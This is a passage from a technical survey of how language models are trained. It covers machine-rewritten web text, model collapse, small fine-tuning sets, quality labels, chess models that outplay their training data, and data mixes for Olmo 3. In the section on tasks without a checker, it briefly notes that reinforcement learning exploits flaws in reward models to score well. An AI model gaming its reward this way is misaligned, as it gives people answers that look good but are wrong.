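Abdin and colleagues compromised on the proportions. In trials at 7 billion parameters, a mix with more synthetic text averaged 0.8 points higher than theirs but scored 3 points lower on TriviaQA. Another mix, without the rewritten pages, matched theirs on average and scored 6.9 points higher on TriviaQA, so it would have been a better choice for a developer who cared mainly about facts.

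### Narrow strengths and the larger teacher

The finished phi-4 is just as uneven. It beat GPT-4o, its much stronger teacher model, on graduate-level science questions (56.1 to 50.6) and competition mathematics (80.4 to 74.6). On SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts, it scored 3.0 to GPT-4o's 39.4. On a test of following detailed instructions, it scored 63.0, compared with 78.7 for Qwen 2.5, a model of the same size.

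Microsoft says post-training taught phi-4 to decline SimpleQA questions it could not answer, which lowers its score but is better behaviour than guessing. The base model did score higher than Qwen's 5.4, but it was still far behind GPT-4o, and Microsoft accepts that a small model can store only a limited number of facts. It also acknowledges phi-4's weakness in following instructions and predicts that synthetic data aimed at the problem would fix it. Phi-1 had similar gaps. It was limited to Python, lacked knowledge of less common software packages, and did much worse when a prompt contained grammatical mistakes.

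Another objection is that the phi models owe their quality to a larger model that was itself trained on web text. Abdin and colleagues concede that earlier phi models mostly reproduced GPT-4's abilities, but they take the fact that phi-4 outperformed its teacher model as evidence that it did more than this. This is reasonable, because they checked the teacher model's output by sampling several answers to each question and keeping the most common one, and by running synthetic code against tests. But the questions, passages and code they started from came largely from the web and from books, and questions written by people proved much more useful than synthetic ones. Synthetic text reduced the amount of web text needed to train phi-4 itself, but the whole process still depended on the web.

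### How rewriting works

A small, cheap generator may be enough for rewriting, because the facts come from an existing page, whereas a generator writing a textbook from a topic has to rely on what it learned in training. The developer gives the generator a page and an instruction such as "Rewrite the document as a comprehensive FAQ", discards failed outputs, and mixes the rest with ordinary web text. In this invented example, one poor page becomes two pieces of training text.

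| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Original page | Home > Forum > Log in. Re: white stuff in kettle??? its limescale mate, half vinegar half water, boil it, leave an hr n rinse. worked 4 me lol |
| Clear passage | The white deposit in a kettle is limescale. To remove it, boil equal parts of vinegar and water in the kettle, leave for an hour and rinse. |
| Question and answer | What is the white deposit in a kettle, and how can it be removed? It is limescale. Boil equal parts of vinegar and water in the kettle, leave for an hour and rinse. |

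A quality classifier would probably have discarded this page, even though its advice was correct. Abdin and colleagues at Microsoft suggest that rewriting has another benefit. If a fact appears only in forum posts, a model trained on them will give it a low probability in an assistant's reply, and rewriting puts the fact into the style in which users will ask for it. But rewriting does not check facts. If the post had recommended the wrong liquid, the new version would probably repeat the mistake in more authoritative prose. The Microsoft team found that even minor errors in a source page could make the text derived from it much worse.

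*Rephrasing the Web* (Maini and colleagues, 2024) introduced machine rewriting of web text for general pretraining. According to Datology AI's *BeyondWeb*, the method made training more than three times as fast. NVIDIA then applied it on a far larger scale in Nemotron-CC, using several rewriting instructions. The developers of the Chinese model Kimi K2 used it to get more training data from scarce text. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (Jiao and Xiong, 2026) reports that they rewrote their collection of knowledge-rich text up to 10 times. A model trained on the same fact in 10 wordings is less likely to memorise any one of them.

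Datology AI compared its own rewritten data, BeyondWeb, with public datasets. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 180 billion tokens averaged 63.7% on 14 tests with BeyondWeb, 7.1 points more than with the lightly filtered web dataset RedPajama and 2.6 more than with the best of Nemotron-CC's synthetic text. The model trained on BeyondWeb matched RedPajama's final score after 23 billion tokens. The comparison favours BeyondWeb because Datology rewrote carefully selected pages from DCLM, while the baselines drew most of their text from RedPajama, so some of the gain must come from the better pages.

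In its smaller experiments, text made by simply summarising web pages was nearly as useful as Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories that a larger model wrote from topics. The generator's knowledge is therefore not the main source of the benefit of rewriting. Having a model continue existing pages was little better than repeating them.

### Prompts, generators and proportions

Two large studies varied one choice at a time. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters and measured their loss on varied, mostly natural text. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data*, mostly trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 12 tests.

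The instruction given to the rewriting model had the largest effect on scores. Niklaus's team rewrote good FineWeb pages and trained models on half rewritten and half original text. Average scores were highest when the pages were rewritten as worked mathematics problems (15.3), followed by tables (14.8), lists of questions and answers (14.5), and tutorials (14.3). Training on the original pages alone gave 11.8, and training on the DCLM dataset gave 13.8. Of five instructions taken from Nemotron-CC, only the one that asked for varied questions and answers beat DCLM, with 14.6.

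A bigger generator rarely helped. For the mathematics problems, a generator with one billion parameters did better than one with 27 billion. Kang's team found that a generator with 8 billion parameters beat one with 3 billion, but that using 70 billion gave no further improvement and made one kind of rewriting worse. The minimum size differed between the two studies, perhaps because their instructions differed in difficulty. Niklaus's team found one complicated instruction for which a generator with 4 billion parameters beat one with one billion.

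Variety in rewritten text may matter more than how closely the rewriting model follows instructions. Qwen 3 followed the mathematics instruction in all 1,000 sampled outputs, while only 68% of SmolLM2's outputs had complete solutions, but the model trained on SmolLM2's text performed better. In a larger sample, 7,619 of Qwen 3's 10,000 outputs began with the same word. Jiao and Xiong report a related difficulty in filtering rewritten text. Methods that scored each document separately, including the FineWeb-Edu classifier, failed to improve a 400-million-parameter model, whereas methods that accounted for how documents work together did improve it. Rewritten documents are so similar that individual scores are of little use in choosing which to keep.

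Rewriting also improved pages that a filter would discard. Niklaus's team trained a model on FineWeb's least educational pages, and it scored 8.8. When they rewrote such pages as tutorials and mixed them in equal parts with good pages, the score was 13.0, higher than with good pages alone. Rewriting good pages worked even better, so the quality of the source still mattered.

Both studies found that synthetic text works best when mixed with natural text, but they differ on the best proportion. Kang and colleagues found that models learned no faster from rewritten text alone than from an unfiltered crawl, while models trained on a mix with one third rewritten text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast in longer runs. The best share was about 30%. Niklaus and colleagues got their highest scores with 60% to 80% synthetic text. The results probably differ because the studies used different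 measures. Kang and colleagues measured loss on natural text, which rises when a model drifts away from ordinary writing, while many of the 12 tests used by Niklaus and colleagues favour short, direct answers. Text rewritten as tables raised the score on SQuAD, a reading test, by 18.7 points, and that gain alone adds about 1.6 points to the average. The same text lowered the score on HellaSwag, where DCLM remained better.

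### Model collapse

Natural text also guards against model collapse, the decline in quality that can follow when models train on the output of earlier models. A bell curve shows the mechanism. Fit one to 100 numbers, draw 100 new numbers from the fitted curve, fit another to those, and repeat. The standard fit slightly underestimates the variance, so with n numbers per round and a true variance v₀, the expected variance after t rounds is

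$$\mathbb{E}[v_t]=v_0\left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)^{t}$$

After 100 rounds, only 37% of the expected variance is left. Extreme values disappear first, and later rounds can't recover them because the data no longer contains any trace of them. In language, the equivalents are rare words, unusual opinions and obscure facts. But if 10 of the 100 numbers in every round come from the original source, the expected variance settles at about 95% of its true value, because those numbers restore some of the lost variance each time.

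Kang and colleagues trace the term "model collapse" to Shumailov and colleagues (2023), who trained models repeatedly on their own output. Two 2024 studies by Dohmatob and colleagues found that a single round of training on synthetic data could raise perplexity, and that as little as 1% synthetic data could harm a 124-million-parameter model trained on simple stories. Kang's team objects that the theory in this work relies on very simplified models and that the language experiments use narrow tasks.

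Their own results support the warning for one kind of text. Training only on textbooks generated from keywords gave clearly higher loss, and in short runs even a mix of those textbooks and natural text did worse than the crawl. Rewritten pages mixed with natural text showed no such harm, as the bell curve would suggest, since a rewritten page still carries information from outside the generator. But Kang's team tested only one generation, so the study provides little evidence about models whose "natural" text already includes the output of several earlier generations.

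The same study fitted scaling laws to its mixtures and projected a lower minimum loss for nearly all of them than for the crawl alone. The mixture with the lowest projected minimum was one third text rewritten in a clear style. If these projections are correct, rewriting improves the best performance a model can reach as well as how fast it learns. However, the crawl was unfiltered and the test text was cleaner than the crawl, so ordinary filtering might also have lowered the minimum loss.

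### From small models to the largest

The benefit shows little sign of shrinking in models of up to 8 billion parameters. BeyondWeb's lead over Nemotron-CC's synthetic text was 3.1 points at 1 billion parameters, 2.0 at 3 billion and 2.6 at 8 billion. Niklaus's team found similar gains from 500 million to 6.2 billion parameters. But the largest models in both studies were trained on far fewer tokens per parameter than developers now use, about 22 for BeyondWeb and only about 3 for Niklaus's team. And in Kang's fitted curves, with training text held at 50 billion tokens, larger models tolerated less synthetic text and gained less from added textbooks.

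Small models would plausibly benefit most because they can store few facts, so giving up some of them for better reasoning is worthwhile. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters can hold the facts and still reason well, and the experiments with unfiltered text suggest that irrelevant pages also harm it less. The Phi-4 results don't establish whether the exchange is still worthwhile at that size, because Phi-4 is small by current standards. Its report also includes no model of the same size trained on web text alone.

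Datology AI lists Kimi K2 and GPT-5 among the large models whose developers report using or benefiting from rewritten text. These reports show what the developers expect to work, but measuring the gain would require training a second model of the same size without rewritten text. The largest models also have no stronger model to write textbook-style training text for them. Rewriting partly avoids this problem, since generators with a few billion parameters seem to be enough and the facts come from the original text.

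## Labelled examples of good output, and whether a model can exceed them

Phi-1 owed most of its score to a small set of exercises that came last in training and resembled the test. Post-training applies the same idea to assistants. Developers collect prompts with good answers and continue training the base model on them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but usually only the answer's tokens count towards the loss, so it learns to write replies rather than prompts. Because the model imitates its examples, it may seem unable to do better than whoever wrote them.

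### Demonstrations and preferences

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT in three steps. The OpenAI team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on good answers that 40 contractors wrote for about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to adjust InstructGPT towards answers that the reward model scored highly. This step needed no human answers.

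The contractors preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They chose InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time when the two models were the same size.

The examples had to match what customers asked for. Ouyang's team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, and compared every version with the one trained only on the contractors' answers. InstructGPT won 73% of its comparisons with that model, the FLAN version 30% and the T0 version 27%. Customers asked for a piece of writing in nearly half of their prompts and for classification, a common task in public collections, in only 3.5%.

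The new training also lowered scores on some public tests, including HellaSwag. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the last step reversed much of the drop.

### A thousand good answers

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) dropped the rankings and the reinforcement learning, and cut the demonstrations to 1,000. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, wrote 200 themselves, and took 50 from an existing collection of tasks. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on this set and named the result LIMA, then asked people to compare its answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. People judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

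In trials with a smaller model, filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality raised ratings by half a point on a six-point scale. Varied questions worked better than uniform how-to articles, and adding examples without more variety did little. Perplexity on held-out examples did not track the quality of the model's answers, so the team decided when to stop training by reading the outputs.

In early 2025, two groups tried the same approach on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, gathered 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write out reasoning and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted questions and those that either of two Qwen models could already solve. They then chose 1,000 of the remaining questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with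 long reasoning. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The table compares the results with those from other training sets on AIME, competition problems and graduate-level science questions.

| Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 chosen only for variety | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
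| The selected 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |
| 800,000 from DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

AIME has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. The model trained on the selected 1,000 examples therefore scored within one question of the model trained on all 59,000, and four questions higher than the model trained on a random 1,000.

The model in the last row had far more training examples, but they also came from a stronger teacher, DeepSeek-R1, so its higher score can't be attributed to the amount of data alone. On AIME, the models trained on examples from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini came close to their teachers' scores without passing them. DeepSeek-R1 scores 79.8%, and its student model scores 72.6%. Gemini scores 60.0%, and its student model scored 50.0%, or 56.7% when the team made it reason for longer by inserting the word "Wait" each time the reasoning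 was about to end.

The answers in the examples didn't all have to be correct. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 answers correct, so the model must have learned mainly how to work through a problem.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, chose 817 training problems from tens of millions, keeping those that even strong reasoning models often failed to solve. Their model scored 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH. They compare the AIME score with 6.5% for an earlier approach that used about 100 times as much data. A fairer baseline is the 26.7% scored by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model LIMO started from, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), which makes the gain about 30 points.

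Later work mostly agrees. *LIMI* (2025) reports that a model trained on 78 examples of agent tasks, which take many steps to complete, scored about 57%, compared with 41% for one trained on 10,000 examples. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that repeating a few reasoning examples works better than adding more. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that fewer than 1,000 examples are often enough and that more can lower performance.

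### Whether examples teach or only bring out

Zhou and colleagues explain LIMA's success with their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later examples only teach it which style and format to use. Ye and colleagues extend the idea to reasoning, noting that Llama 2 was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens of all kinds, while Llama 3 was trained on 3.7 trillion for mathematical reasoning alone. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) likewise concludes from s1 that the ability to reason is latent in the pretrained weights. If the hypothesis is right, LIMA and s1 are no argument against web-scale text, because their few examples work only on a model already trained on trillions of tokens.

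Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the claim by fine-tuning Llama and Mistral models on growing numbers of examples, up to 10,000 or more for some tasks. Accuracy in mathematics, programming and questions that need several facts kept rising as a power law. The models' formatting mistakes stopped falling after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but their reasoning mistakes kept falling.

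They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of new GSM8K problems and the arithmetic version solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers using the LIMA study's judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the arithmetic version 0.24% of the time. This weakens LIMA's evidence, which consisted largely of such preferences.

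Steady improvement doesn't show where an ability comes from, though. More examples could teach the model new reasoning or help it use what it already has more reliably. One of the team's results fits the second explanation. Fine-tuning on reasoning examples that contained no recent facts raised the number of correct answers about 100 recent events from 8 to 32.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the vague words in the hypothesis with a quantity. Let θ be the model's parameters and T a task. The complexity of reaching a score of δ is the length of the shortest program P that gets there with access to the model:

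$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\text{length}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

A program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the parameters. The hypothesis is then that a short program is enough for many hard tasks. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the team searched for short programs that work, which gives an upper bound on it.

The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 72.2% on GSM8K with a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes. Without such a program, the pretrained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reached 67.6% with a program after pretraining, but none of the programs tried got it above 1.1% without pretraining.

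The critics are also partly right, because the best performance takes far more information than good performance does. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. A program that long is roughly the size of the model itself and could replace every parameter, so it makes little sense to say that it only brings out what was already there. Full post-training then raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4% to 82.8%, although its post-training data included GSM8K's training problems. The hypothesis is therefore best treated as a matter of degree, since a few hundred bytes are still enough for good performance on some tasks.

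### Quality labels inside pretraining

Developers can also keep every document in the pretraining data and put a label in front of each one to mark it as good or bad. They then put the label for good text at the start of every prompt to the finished model. This way, the model can learn facts and grammar from poor text without imitating it by default.

In 2023, Korbak and colleagues labelled training text with two markers, one for text that scored well on human preferences and one for text that scored badly. According to *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), the resulting model produced less toxic text, even without a prompt.

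*Steerable by Design* (2026) explains the mechanism with a model trained on two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. Without labels, the model has to infer the source s from the text so far, c, and its prediction of the next word w is a weighted average over the two sources:

$$P(w\mid c)=\sum_{s}P(s\mid c)\,P(w\mid c,s)$$

Suppose the right next word has a probability of 0.9 in careful text and 0.4 in careless text. If the prompt is equally likely to come from either, the model gives the right word a probability of 0.65. A few careless sentences in the prompt lower that probability towards 0.4, while a label that identifies the text as careful raises it back to 0.9.

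Labels can therefore help with wrong text as well as irrelevant text, because a labeller who knows the answer can mark which of two contradictory pages is true. A classifier that scores style does not measure whether a page is true.

The technique was in use before it was applied to data quality. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) traces it to CTRL, a 2019 model whose training documents began with a code for their source. The same study puts each page's web address before its text, much as Allen-Zhu and Li suggested after their experiments with junk biographies.

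In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied quality labels at a larger scale. A language model rated documents on style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency, and the NVIDIA team turned the ratings into five labels from low to high. They trained two models with 7.5 billion parameters on the same mixture of roughly 100 billion tokens, one with labels on the mathematics and code and one without. The labels raised the average score on eight tests from 43.1 to 48.7. MATH rose from 42.2 to 53.9 and MMLU from 40.4 to 42.7, while ARC-Challenge fell from 58.1 to 56.1.

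In a related experiment, the team continued training a model that had already seen 95 billion tokens. Training on labelled text reached the same scores with up to 2.8 times less compute, counting the compute used to rate the documents. The gain nearly vanished when the prompt had no label. On a programming test, models trained without labels levelled off below the score reached by models trained with them. Labels may therefore raise the best score a model can reach from a fixed dataset, as well as speed up learning.

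The benefit was less clear for a 12-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 18 trillion tokens. More training on mathematical text lowered its MATH score from 77.6 to 66.1 without labels and to 69.6 with them, so labels reduced the decline but did not prevent it. The comparisons show that labels work better than treating all text alike. They don't show whether labels work better than a good filter, because they don't include a version that discards the low-rated documents.

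### Chess models that outplayed their authors

A quality label directs a model towards the best authors in its training data, but it isn't obvious that the label helps the model exceed them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can do so through imitation alone. They used chess because ratings measure a player's strength precisely. They built three training sets from about a billion human games on the website Lichess, each excluding players rated above a different limit (1000, 1300 or 1500).

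For each set, a model with 50 million parameters learned to predict the next character of the written moves. It was not given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program, at three levels of strength, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

The outcome depended on temperature, a setting that controls how a model chooses among its predictions. At temperature τ, the usual method changes each probability p(y) to

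$$p_\tau(y)=\frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'}p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move as often as the players did. Lower temperatures make it pick the most likely move more often. If there are only two possible moves and one has a probability of 0.6, lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises that probability to 0.98.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500, clearly stronger than anyone in their training data. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating.

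The theory behind this is short. Suppose that k experts label the same kinds of input equally often, and that the model learns their combined behaviour perfectly. Its predictions are then the average of theirs, and so is its expected reward R:

$$R(\bar f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\le\max_i R(f_i)$$

An average can't exceed its largest member, so at a temperature of 1 the model is never better than the best expert. At a temperature near zero, it always gives the answer with the most support, as in a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model beats the best expert at sufficiently low temperatures exactly when that vote does. They also prove that the vote beats the best expert when there is only one expert, who makes random mistakes, and when several experts are each reliable on different inputs and guess elsewhere.

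Take three players who each choose the better of two moves 60% of the time, with independent errors. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

$$0.6^3+3\times0.6^2\times0.4=0.216+0.432=0.648$$

Eleven such players would be right 75% of the time, and 101 would be right about 98% of the time. The table shows how much the result depends on the kind of error.

| Three players | Each player | Model at temperature 1 | Model near temperature 0 |
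|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time, independent errors | 60% | 60% | 64.8% |
| Right 60% of the time, all wrong on the same positions | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Right 40% of the time, independent errors | 40% | 40% | 35.2% |

When everyone makes the same mistake, the vote repeats it and the gain disappears. When most players are wrong, the vote makes things worse.

The chess results fit this account. Lowering the temperature of the 1000-rated model raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points across positions, but by more than 5 in some positions. The gain came largely from a few positions where one player might blunder but most would not.

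Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of variety. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 who makes random slips, but a player rated 1500 doesn't play like a 2000 who makes them. In positions common enough to compare, moves did vary less in the set with stronger players. But 1500 may also be close to the limit for a model this small that plays without a board, which would explain equally well why none of the three rated much higher. Training a larger model on the same games could distinguish between the two explanations.

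### Shared mistakes and specialists

People often share mistakes, so a majority vote can't be the only way for a model to outperform the people who wrote its training text. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied this with invented facts about fictional people and places. The training text came from simulated experts, each with some right and some wrong beliefs.

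A model fine-tuned on data from 100 experts, who each knew only 20% of the facts, answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The right answer was the most common one, though not a majority, because the wrong answers were scattered across many alternatives.

A second route is to learn each subject from the people who know it. For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that a model can exceed both only if

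$$\mathbb{E}\left[(r_a-r_b)(g_a-g_b)\right]>0$$

Here r is how well an expert answers a question, and g is the share of the text on that question that the expert wrote. Each expert has to write more on the questions they answer better. In the simulation, experts who each knew just 1% of the facts could together produce a nearly perfect model, if there were enough of them and they wrote mostly about their own fields.

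A clear purpose for curation is to meet this condition. A lawyer's page on contracts helps most if amateur pages that share a misconception don't outnumber it. A filter that favours specialists on their own subjects brings the data closer to meeting the condition, while one that favours a particular style may not.

The third route is to combine facts that no single expert knew together. For example, one expert might know who wrote a book and another where that writer was born. A 1-billion-parameter model answered 34% of such combined questions directly, against 20% for a shortcut based on which facts occur together. Rewording the training text raised this to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate fact raised it above 60%. The written step turns one unfamiliar question into two familiar ones, so reasoning helps the model use knowledge scattered across many authors.

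### Rewards from a checker

None of these routes produces an answer whose parts are missing from the training text, and Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is not evidence of new solutions. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks doesn't require anyone to have written a good solution. The developer supplies a problem and a program that checks answers, for example by comparing them with a known result or running software tests. The model makes several attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

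DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known example. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) describes how its training gave one reward for the right final answer and another for the right format, without judging the reasoning. The model developed habits such as checking its own work, although nobody rewarded them directly.

A common version of the method compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. With a reward r of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the weight on attempt i is

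$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward and σ_r its standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, the weights are zero (a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero) and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all eight succeed.

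Problems of medium difficulty are therefore the useful ones, and selection matters here too. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* cites an experiment in which training on 1,389 selected problems worked at least as well as training on all 8,523.

Because the model learns only from its own successes, some researchers doubt that this training adds anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after the training by counting the problems each solved at least once in k attempts (pass@k). The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but their base models solved more with many. Imitating a stronger teacher, by contrast, did add new ways of reasoning.

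Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found much the same for five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 0.5 points. Adding 20 worked solutions from a teacher in each of three rounds, for problems at or just beyond the edge of what the model could solve, raised the share by 9.8 points over the base models. A few good examples thus let the models learn from problems they had previously only failed. But a model stronger than any available teacher would need another source of examples.

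This is evidence of a limit on what reinforcement learning adds to the base model, which is different from a limit set by the authors' skill. A base model may combine known steps in ways that none of the authors did, but too rarely to be useful in practice. Reliability also affects what a model can do, since raising the accuracy of each step from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance that a 100-step argument succeeds from 37% to 90%.

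The measure also overstates base models' ability on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would produce the right answer at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time.

A May 2026 result disproves the strict claim that a model can't exceed its authors. An internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder (2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. A majority vote can't explain this, because no author had the answer. The model must have combined known ideas in a new way or found new ones.

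### Tasks without a checker

Mathematics and programming are unusual because answers can be checked easily and reliably. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, advises developers to make tasks checkable wherever they can, but acknowledges that general helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way. *SARL* (2026) describes the same obstacle in fields where the right answer is ambiguous. No program can settle whether an essay is good, advice suits the person who asked for it, or a business strategy is wise.

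For such tasks, developers fall back on reward models like InstructGPT's. These can still make a model somewhat better than the people who wrote its examples, because people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. But the model can improve only in ways the raters notice, and reinforcement learning also finds answers that score well because of flaws in the reward model.

When GPT-4o judged the two arithmetic models, it overwhelmingly preferred the one that gave fluent answers but got 85% of the problems wrong. An answer key exposed that mistake, but there is no answer key for a legal opinion or a medical consultation. In those fields, a model's quality still depends on the knowledge of the people who write and rank its examples, which is one reason developers pay experts to do it.

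## How developers of released models combine web text and curated text

Most developers of large models use both web text and curated text. They train first on a broad mixture made up largely of filtered web pages, then finish on a smaller mixture of better or more specialised text. Their reports are weaker evidence than fixed-budget experiments because they often don't explain why a team made its choices, and because a new model usually changes the architecture, compute and data all at once. When several teams make the same choice, it may be right, or they may have copied it from one another. The most useful reports are the few that include trials in which only the data changed.

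### Broad text first, better text last

Developers call the last part of pretraining "midtraining" or "annealing." *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting whether a model was trained on a given text, describes midtraining as further training on a smaller, better mixture of data with a falling learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters.

The Allen Institute pretrained OLMo 2 on a corpus of 3.9 trillion tokens, then finished training it on smaller mixes of 50, 100 or 300 billion tokens. Filtered web text made up about half of each final mix, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). In its successor, Olmo 3, web pages make up 76% of the pretraining mix and 27% of the midtraining mix.

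Ettinger and colleagues give two reasons for saving some text until the end of training. A source of 5 billion tokens makes up less than 0.1% of a 6-trillion-token run, too little to have much effect, but 5% of the final 100 billion tokens. Collections of questions and answers also raise test scores so much that they would hide the effects of other sources in pretraining trials. Both reasons are practical, and neither is evidence that a model learns more from good text at the end than from the same text spread through training.

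### Dolma 3, the data behind Olmo 3

The web part of Dolma 3 started as 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents. Hand-written rules and a language check removed 84.6% of them, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, about 4% of the original. Ettinger and colleagues knew from Fang's experiments that pages with many copies tend to be better, but they removed the copies so that they could choose which pages to repeat. Classifiers then sorted the pages into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 quality bands.

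To set the proportions, the team trained many models with 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens of a different mixture. They trained about five models for every source or topic they were comparing. For each test, they fitted a formula that predicts the error from the proportions, then searched for the mixture with the lowest average predicted error. Scarce text can look more useful in such short trials than it will be in the full run, where it is repeated, but the team limited this risk by capping most sources at roughly four to seven passes.

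| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mix | Share of the mix | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | 0.6 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.8 |
| Program code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| ArXiv papers | 21 billion | 51 billion | 0.9% | 2.4 |
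| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.04% | 0.7 |

Among web pages, the trials favoured those about science and software. When the team tested the new topic proportions on models with 1 billion parameters, the error fell by an average of 0.056 bits per byte. It rose on 13 of 54 tests, but never by more than 0.035. Optimising for question-answering, mathematics or code alone produced a different mixture each time.

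The last decision was how often to repeat pages within a topic. To draw 250 billion tokens from a trillion, an ordinary filter keeps one copy of each page in the best quarter. The team got better results by including several copies of the top 5% and single copies of other pages, which leaves fewer distinct pages. In one example from their report, they discard the worst 40% of the pages and repeat the top 5% seven times.

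### Trials of the final 100 billion tokens

For midtraining, Ettinger's team usually tested one candidate dataset at a time. They continued training a model on 5 billion tokens of the candidate and 5 billion of web text, then compared it with a model that had continued on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. They tested 25 math sources in 80 of these short runs and kept five of the sources. More than half of the final mix is synthetic.

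The team also trained on complete mixes of 100 billion tokens, two of which they deliberately skewed. The table gives average scores.

| Final mix | Science questions | Other multiple choice | General question-answering | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web, questions and instructions | 66.3 | 78.1 | 72.5 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| Web, mathematics, code and reasoning | 62.5 | 69.6 | 65.9 | 60.8 | 35.6 |
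| Balanced mix | 66.4 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 57.3 | 31.2 |

This is some of the clearest evidence in any developer's report, because only the data changed. A stage less than 2% as long as the main pretraining run changed the mathematics score by 33 points. Training on the best mix for mathematics gave scores 7 to 8 points lower than training on the balanced mix, both on general question-answering and on multiple-choice questions outside science.

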